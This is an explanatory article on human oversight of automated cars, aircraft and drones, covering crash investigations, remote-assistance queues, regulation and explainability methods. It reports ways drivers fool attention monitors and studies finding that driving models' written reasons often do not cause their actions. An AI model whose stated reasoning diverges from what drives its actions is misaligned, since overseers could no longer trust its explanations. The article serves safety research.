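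This left the operator as the main protection. She had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip and was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

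The NTSB considered prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so the Uber operator's television watching may be relevant to conscientious supervisors too, even if it was misconduct. Uber had reason to expect such distraction, because in the 11 months to February 2018 it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule, and dismissed nine of them. Its cameras filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked those of the operator who watched television.

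About five months before the crash, Uber had removed another protection, a second employee who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. It gave that task to the driver so that it could run more cars. The company had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so she had often seen the system work.

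### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot gives ordinary car owners a similar task. It is an SAE Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it continuously. NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. It expanded the investigation in 2022 to examine whether Autopilot made drivers' supervision less effective.

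Early evidence suggested that drivers could satisfy Tesla's checks without paying attention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reported that in crashes with video, the emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes, the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, even though the data showed their hands on the wheel. Nine of those cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* reported evidence that most of the drivers under review had complied with Tesla's alerts.

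NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, including 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. In 78 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. These figures do not give a failure rate for supervision, because crash records omit the cases in which drivers corrected Autopilot in time. But they show that some drivers failed to respond even with more time than many people need to take over in experiments.

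In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. According to NHTSA's summary of the recall notice, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering function simpler to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver, especially away from motorways. It could also suspend drivers from using that function if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for the wide range of conditions in which Tesla let them use it.

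NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry into whether Tesla's recall had worked, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The agency cited crashes in cars that had already received the update and the results of its own preliminary tests. It also cited Tesla's statements that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA had not yet judged the remedy inadequate.

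Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also requires constant supervision. NHTSA began investigating how it behaves in poor visibility in 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars in March 2026, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report. The agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. A separate inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), it covers 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

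A driver can also override the system shortly before a crash. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (2026) reported one such case in July, which NHTSA is also investigating. An override alone does not show whether the driver was correcting an error, reacting too late or making a mistake, so investigators also need to know what the car was doing beforehand.

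### Keeping supervisors attentive

Many cars check the driver's attention by measuring small movements of the steering wheel. This is cheap, but the Autopilot crashes showed that drivers can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road. In a month-long IIHS trial published in 2024, 14 drivers new to Autopilot triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Escalated warnings fell by about two-thirds after the first week because drivers learned to respond sooner. Many also learned how long they could look away or do something else between reminders, and the drivers did not become more attentive overall.

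Cameras that follow the driver's face and eyes measure attention more closely than steering-wheel sensors do. In 2022, AAA, the American motoring federation, tested four cars with drivers who looked down and kept their hands off the wheel. The cars with cameras warned drivers about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than the cars that relied on the steering wheel, a difference of well over a kilometre at motorway speed.

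Drivers can also defeat cameras. Soha described owners covering the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wearing sunglasses to confuse the eye tracking. NBC News found dozens of videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, including 17 posted in 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an American congressman, complained that some cars displayed a message when they detected drowsiness, telling the driver to stay focused while using FSD. He thought tired drivers might take it as advice to switch the system on.

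A driver who is looking at a hazard may still not respond to it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Yet 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Some apparently expected the car to avoid it. A camera would have rated these drivers attentive, so monitoring that meets every requirement can still miss this kind of failure.

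Training works better when trainees experience failures of the automation. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people use a computer aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more carefully than those who had only been told that it could fail. The experience reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Airlines can give pilots this kind of training in a simulator every few months, but car buyers have no equivalent.

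Limits on workload address the competition for attention that Parasuraman and Manzey identified. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people per car, so that the one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road. It also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, which is still eight times Bainbridge's half-hour limit. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB welcomed the changes, but said only that they began to address the problem.

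### One pilot at the controls

Having a second pilot in the cockpit is one way airlines protect against a lapse by the first. Manufacturers have proposed relaxing this on long flights. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one of the two pilots on board would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot on board.

EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew and single-pilot operations and published the results in 2025. The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded that with current cockpit designs they could not sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Single-pilot operations would be even harder to justify because they have no second pilot as a backup.

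The hazards they identified included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated with nobody there to notice. The pilot would also lose the cross-checks that catch ordinary mistakes, and would need to leave the controls to use the toilet. The resting pilot would be a poor emergency replacement, because people who have just woken can remain groggy for many minutes. Taking over would therefore be harder for the resting pilot than for a fallback user, who may be watching a film but is awake.

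The study found that the evidence did not support a claim that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. In aviation, the applicant has to show this. The study did not show how many accidents one-pilot cruising would cause. New equipment might change the conclusion, for example by detecting an incapacitated pilot and landing the aircraft, but it would have to replace both the second pilot's physical control of the aircraft and their judgement about what the first pilot is doing.

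### False comfort and blame

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they mostly assume people can perform the oversight, despite evidence that they often cannot. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable and diverts attention from whether anyone should use it. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

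In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident, and so protect the technology and its maker, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The legal aftermath in Tempe fits her description, although the operator's conduct makes it an imperfect example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule and could have prevented the death by watching the road. But she had no say in the decisions to disable the braking, add the one-second pause or remove her colleague. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA,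 warns in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that car companies tend to excuse bad technology by blaming people for misusing it.

People who study aviation point out that accident reports concentrate on human error, while the faults that people catch rarely make the news. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work if people didn't adapt them to the situation.

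Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019) estimated how often pilots handle aircraft malfunctions. Observers had found that pilots dealt with one on about 20% of normal flights. That rate would mean about 49 million of the 244 million airline departures between 2007 and 2016, compared with roughly 310 accidents involving human error. The comparison overstates how much pilots contribute to safety, because many malfunctions are minor and would not have caused an accident. It also does not separate faults in the automation from other faults, such as a failed pump.

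Crews sometimes catch serious faults. In 2008, faulty sensor data caused the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. The movements injured more than 100 people, but the crew regained control and landed safely. Without a crew, the outcome would have depended entirely on the computers that had mishandled the data.

Airline crews have advantages that most drivers lack. They practise failures in simulators, follow written procedures, check each other, and usually have enough height to recover. The fault also tends to be obvious, as it was on the Qantas flight. Pilots do much worse when they have to doubt a plausible message. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, all 21 airline pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, even though other instruments showed it was healthy. Trained crews also failed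 to recover from the faulty automatic commands in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The evidence from aviation therefore answers Green's objection for some tasks but not others. There is good evidence that trained crews deal with faults that trigger an alarm, but much less that anyone reliably notices an error that a system makes confidently and without an alarm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they include people who review a system's behaviour over weeks as well as those who watch it in real time. Uber's supervisors could have used their recordings for this longer review, without having to react within two seconds. For drivers, Green's test would require a manufacturer to measure how often ordinary drivers catch errors that trigger no alarm after months of use, and to claim no more protection than the results support.

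## Remote staff who assist driverless vehicles and uncrewed aircraft

Driverless taxis and lorries have nobody on board who can take over, so the companies that run them employ people to help from a distance. Most of them give remote assistance, meaning advice or permission to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes the vehicle.

Remote assistants usually respond to requests for help instead of watching for errors, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. But they can help only when the vehicle detects that it needs help, so a car that has classified a trailer as sky will not send a request.

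### One request, step by step

Companies had published little about this work before February 2026, when the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them. The replies from Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and three others describe broadly similar procedures. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, a request runs as follows:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may need to drive around, and sends a question.
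2. Software assigns the question to a free agent with the right training for it.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path. Meanwhile the car stays in control and may settle the matter by itself.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors show at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, often from a different car.

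According to Waymo's letter, the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

May Mobility, which runs driverless public transport, gives its staff more authority to intervene. They can approve manoeuvres that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, so a human is in the loop for those manoeuvres. In all these designs, the vehicle still handles collision avoidance. Aurora told Markey that if one of its driverless lorries got no response from remote staff, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

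### When the answer is wrong

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their replies. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that assurance. The NTSB gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

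An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

The car acted correctly until it received the advice. It can check a suggested path against its sensors, which would detect a cyclist in the way. But it has much less to check a yes-or-no answer against when the question is about something it could not identify. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave that answer.

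Remote staff also help after crashes. The NTSB reported that when a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Moving a car after a collision can be dangerous. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it while pulling over.

### Network delay and staff abroad

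At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of its agents work in the Philippines. Waymo later said it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, and that roughly half its agents are in the United States. Only a specialist team in the United States handles crashes and other emergencies. The Republican congressman Buddy Carter shared Markey's concerns about the overseas staff, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

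Markey argued that distance slows communication, and Waymo replied that the route through the network matters more than distance. Its median one-way delays are about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver would be affected by the delay in both directions, because the video would arrive late and so would the driver's commands. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 4.2 metres during the American round trip and 6.9 metres during the overseas one, before counting the driver's reaction time. The extra fifth of a second hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for advice, because the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene.

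Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. Companies disclosed average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, but Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Tesla's silence matters more, because its staff can drive the car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the car limits them to 16 km/h. Waymo's specialist team has a tool to prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at about 3 km/h. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

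Markey's objection to foreign driving licences is stronger than his point about delay, because an agent's answer may depend on local traffic law. Waymo trains its staff in the Philippines in American road rules but accepts their Philippine licences. Still, the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

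### A team sized for a normal day

How soon a vehicle gets an answer depends largely on how many others are asking. A team can keep up only if

requests per minute × minutes per request < number of staff on duty

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help, so outsiders cannot do this calculation. Waymo's figures give only a rough upper limit on the rate. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, about 43 for each agent on duty, and more than 6.4 million kilometres of driving a week. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the 70 agents on duty could handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 4.6 kilometres driven. The real rate should be well below that, because a team with no spare time would always have a queue.

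A hypothetical fleet of 600 cars with eight remote assistants illustrates a jump in demand. An assistant takes 30 seconds to answer each request, and the car stays stopped until then. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour. When a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving.

| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the fleet | 10 a minute | 60 a minute at first |
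| Requests the team can handle | 16 a minute | 16 a minute |
| Average wait for an assistant | Under 2 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| Cars standing still | About 5 | About 440 |

The normal wait comes from a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random. During the power cut, the queue stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests. The team gives 16 answers a minute to 600 cars, so each car gets one every 37.5 minutes, drives for ten minutes and stands still for the rest. About 280 cars would be stuck within the first ten minutes.

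The company would need at least 29 assistants to keep up, and it could hardly find 21 more trained people in ten minutes. Alternatively, it could program the cars to request help at only one in six of the dark junctions where they would otherwise do so. That would bring demand back to normal without extra staff, but the cars would have to cross the other junctions safely on their own.

### The San Francisco power cut

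On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the company acknowledged that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to congestion.

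Waymo at first refused to disclose how many times its cars stopped during San Francisco's December power outage, calling the number a trade secret. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so there were about two stoppages per car on average. Some accounts mistake the number of stoppages for the number of cars.

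The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. People trying to report blocked roads therefore had to wait for Waymo to respond while the cars blocking those roads were also waiting for its help.

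The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended the service. The company told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that it knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that emergency crews had to move.

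City supervisors asked at the hearing whether using agents in the Philippines had made things worse. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference. The queueing example supports him, since a fifth of a second is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. The number of agents probably mattered much more, but Waymo declined to give its ratio of staff to vehicles or say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

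Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and says it has improved staffing for major incidents. The software change should shorten the queue of requests to remote staff. It also removes some of the confirmations that Waymo introduced as a precaution, so the cars must decide correctly without them in those cases.

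More staff might not have cleared the streets quickly. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

### Rules for remote staff

California's motor vehicle department adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, and the provisions that address problems with emergency services took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. They must also direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported.

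The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars. But companies must now report vehicles that become immobilised, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so regulators should not have to press for those figures again. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a federal bill that would set standards for network delay, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff.

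The European Union limits what remote staff may do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, calls such a person a "remote intervention operator". When it is safe, the operator may:

- switch the automated driving system on or off, or restart it
- tell the vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary
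- after a safe stop, ask the system to move the vehicle somewhere better nearby, at no more than 6 km/h
- change the route or the stopping points
- help passengers

The regulation does not allow the operator to drive, so Tesla's remote control at up to 16 km/h would not comply. After a safe stop, a person may move the vehicle by remote control, but only at up to 6 km/h, within sight and from no more than ten metres away.

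If the manufacturer's safety plan includes a remote operator, the vehicle needs cameras that show its interior and surroundings, and an audiovisual link passengers can use to call. The operator must be able to open any powered passenger doors. After an automatic safe stop, the vehicle may move again only once its own checks, the operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The vehicle must also record requests between the system and the operator.

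These performance requirements set no maximum network delay, waiting time or number of vehicles per operator. An authority worried about a backlog like San Francisco's would have to rely on general duties, such as the duty to avoid disrupting traffic. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking and leaves the remote operator's role unchanged. For valet parking, though, the operating manual must now define every role needed for safe operation and name who is responsible.

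The UN regulations adopted in June leave a similar gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group responsible for them listed remote assistance in May among the topics the original texts had not addressed, and asked for three more years for this and other work. For now, national authorities will probably have to set their own limits on delay and staffing.

### Uncrewed aircraft and the lost link

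The remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft relies on the command link, a radio connection that carries instructions to the aircraft and sends back its position, speed and condition. Small drones often use direct radio or the mobile phone network, while large ones can use a satellite link to fly beyond the horizon. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes at least 0.24 seconds each way, so the pilot sees the result of a command about half a second after giving it.

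A half-second delay is a serious problem when landing by hand, though it matters little in cruise, when the pilot chooses the route and height and the autopilot steers. For years, the US Air Force therefore used crews near the runway to take off and land its Predator and Reaper drones over a direct link, while distant pilots flew the rest of the mission by satellite.

The aircraft detects a lost link by checking for regular messages from the ground. If none arrives, or the messages fail their error checks, it starts a timer. A one-second time limit might make a drone abandon its flight whenever a building briefly blocked the signal. If the limit were ten seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres before it responded.

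When the time runs out, the aircraft follows a response that the operator has programmed in advance:

- **Hold:** it hovers or circles, giving the link time to recover but using up fuel or battery charge.
- **Return:** it climbs clear of obstacles and flies back to base, or to a place where the link should work.
- **Land:** it descends where it is or at a site chosen beforehand.

The right choice depends on how much energy is left. A drone 12 kilometres from base needs ten minutes to return at 20 metres per second. With 15 minutes of battery life, it could hold for three minutes, fly home and still have two minutes in reserve. With eight minutes, it would have to land elsewhere, so the operator needs to choose safe sites before take-off. Flight termination, which deliberately ends the flight, is a last resort.

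Air traffic controllers need to know the programmed response too, because they may have to keep other aircraft out of the way. In the United States, a large uncrewed aircraft can alert them by switching its transponder, the device that identifies it on their screens, to code 7400.

The programmed response to a lost link also depends on the rest of the aircraft working. In April 2006, the pilot of a US border-patrol Predator B switched to a second control console after the first one froze. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped. The pilot did not know why the aircraft was losing height and cut the link, expecting the aircraft to climb and follow its programmed course. Without an engine it could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales, Arizona. In August 2010, a software fault stopped a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone from returning as programmed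 after it lost its link. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

A mobile network failure could cut the links to every drone over a city at once. Unlike the cars in San Francisco, the drones would not have to wait for a person to answer, but they might all fly back to the same base at the same time. Operators therefore need to plan separate return routes and landing times.

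## What explanations can and cannot show

Manufacturers often provide explanations to help drivers, controllers and remote assistants tell when an AI system's output is wrong. An explanation is any information about how the system arrived at an output, such as a highlighted area on a camera image or the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian". It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, even if it is not faithful.

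### Explanations for operators and for engineers

A driver on the motorway has no time to study an explanation. Adults read about four words a second, so a 15-word sentence takes nearly four seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 105 metres in that time, so a driver who started reading 120 metres from a trailer blocking the road would be about 15 metres from it by the end of the sentence.

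Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators may have weeks to study an explanation, and their questions differ from a driver's. A driver needs to know whether to brake now, while an engineer wants to know whether a network that made a mistake with one trailer would repeat it with others.

EASA therefore separates operational explainability, which serves the end user during operation, from explainability used in development and after the event. Its 2024 Concept Paper sets several objectives for applicants to meet in operational explanations. The last column of the table applies four of them to the air traffic controller who receives an AI's advice to turn an aircraft.

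| Objective | What EASA asks for | Example for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The user can judge from the explanation whether the output is appropriate | Both predicted paths and the point where they come too close |
| Level of detail | It suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system | One line at first, with more on request |
| Timing | It suits the urgency and the user's needs | With the recommendation, six minutes ahead |
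| Validity | It rests on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | How far the predicted paths could be wrong |

For development and investigation, the applicant identifies who else needs an explanation and what each of them needs, then chooses methods to provide it. The system should also record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards. In September 2026, EASA said explainability covers a system's intended function, limitations and assumptions as well as its outputs. A controller may therefore need to know in advance that the AI ignores military traffic, which no explanation of a single recommendation would reveal.

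### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected a network's output. The simplest method calculates how much one output, such as the score for "sky", would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. In the trailer example, the map might highlight the trailer's white side.

This would tell an engineer where to look, but not what the network had mistaken the white side for, or why. In an example from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same on one photograph of a dog. A reviewer who saw only the husky map might conclude that the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

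Some maps reveal even less. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Several popular methods still produced similar maps, largely because they traced the edges in the picture. The simple method described above passed the test, but because others failed, an engineer needs to check a method before relying on its maps.

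### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for an AI system's output among the factors that went into it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its cooperating players.

Suppose a system gives a collision-risk score of 0.10 with no obstacle and low speed, 0.50 with an obstacle only, 0.20 with high speed only, and 0.90 with both. To explain the 0.90, software introduces the two factors in each possible order and averages how much each one raises the score.

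| Order | Rise due to the obstacle | Rise due to high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| High speed first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90, but they don't show how the factors combine. The obstacle alone adds 0.40, and high speed alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them.

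This matters to anyone who uses the values to predict what the system would do in other circumstances. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind of error, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out. In words, it is

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

An engineer might expect the score to fall by 0.55 without the obstacle and by 0.25 without high speed, but it falls by 0.70 and 0.40. Each prediction is wrong by 0.15, which gives 0.0225 when squared. The prediction for removing both factors is exactly right. If a tester tries all three changes equally often, the infidelity (the average squared error) is 0.015. If the tester only removes both factors together, the infidelity is zero, so low infidelity means little unless the tester also reports which changes they tried.

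Shapley values also take much more computation as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. Someone must also decide what it means for a factor to be absent. Comparing 130 km/h with a standstill gives different values from comparing it with 80 km/h, and covering part of a camera image with a grey patch may produce a picture unlike any the network was trained on.

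### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Software finds one by searching for a small change that reverses the decision. If the car in the Shapley example brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.60, removing the obstacle would prevent braking by reducing the score to 0.20, and a lower speed would prevent it by reducing the score to 0.50. Both explanations are correct, but a driver who sees only the one about speed may not realise that there is an obstacle.

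The search can also find useless answers. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a network classify an image differently, but an engineer learns nothing about trailers from them. The search therefore has to be limited to realistic changes.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took this approach with real road scenes. They erased an object named as the reason in a driving model's explanation, filled in the background with image-editing software, and ran the model again. They rejected unconvincing edits, such as one that removed a vehicle but left the red glow of its tail lights, since a model could still infer the vehicle's presence.

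### Readable intermediate outputs

Engineers can also divide driving into stages whose outputs people can read. One stage turns camera and radar data into a list of objects with their types and positions. Others predict how the objects will move and plan a path around them. A display can draw the objects and the path over a view of the road without further calculation.

The classifications recorded by Uber's software were valuable after the Tempe crash because they let investigators see how it kept reclassifying the pedestrian, which a saliency map would not have shown.

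The list of objects may still be wrong, and it does not explain why the network left something out. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns sensor data into the vehicle's path. Developers can train the network to list objects as well, but the path may not depend on the list. In that case, a correct list is no evidence that the vehicle will avoid the objects on it.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

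Since 2025, several developers have released vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a path for the vehicle. The best known are the Alpamayo models from the chip maker NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the original version works:

1. The model receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent movement.
2. A language model writes a short reason that links something in the scene to a driving decision, such as moving left because a stopped lorry is blocking the right side of the lane.
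3. A second network uses the images and the text to produce 64 points along the car's future path, ten for each second.

NVIDIA tried to keep poor reasons out of its training examples. Earlier collections contained vague advice to be cautious and irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some of the reasons cited events from later in the video, which the driver could not yet have seen.

NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model with 32 billion parameters, in June and claimed that it provides the interpretability needed for safety validation and work with regulators. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, introduced a version with two billion parameters for use inside the car. To save computing, this version writes reasons only when needed. If it treated the road with the trailer as routine, it might write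 no reasons for an investigator to examine.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, considers long written reasoning too slow for real-time driving. It also warns that the reason a model writes before choosing a path may not have caused that choice.

### Testing whether the reasons cause the action

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Writing out reasons may help a model drive better even if those reasons do not describe how it chose its action.

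Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the text while keeping the images the same. If the path depends on the text, replacing "keep to the lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models, reversing the stated decision in some tests and deleting the text in others. Because any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to see how much the path depended on the images.

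The table gives their results for the three models, all tested on the same set of real driving scenes. Distances are average shifts in the planned path.

| Test | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Delete the text | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | Under 0.01 m |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |
| Path goes to the stated side | 66 of 74 scenes | 59 of 121 scenes | 71 of 155 scenes |

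AutoVLA's path usually went to the side stated in its text, but deleting the text affected the path more than reversing its meaning did. The text was mostly an accurate description of the path and had little influence on the choice of path.

Reversing the text affected Alpamayo-1.5 more, but still only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. The model's path went to the stated side less than half the time. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers judged the side by where the path ended, and a car that moves slightly to the right on a left-hand bend can still finish on the left.

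When Manalu and colleagues erased the objects that the models had named, the models' new explanations no longer mentioned them, but the new paths did not always match those explanations. A reviewer who checked only whether the explanations changed with the scene would have missed the mismatch.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in a driving simulator for Uber AV Labs. They inserted text that made a model called ORION plan to cover less distance, then shuffled the words into nonsense. The shuffled text reduced the planned distance by almost the same amount, about 0.43 metres over three seconds. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the reduction. ORION's text often agreed with its driving, but the text did not influence the path through its meaning.

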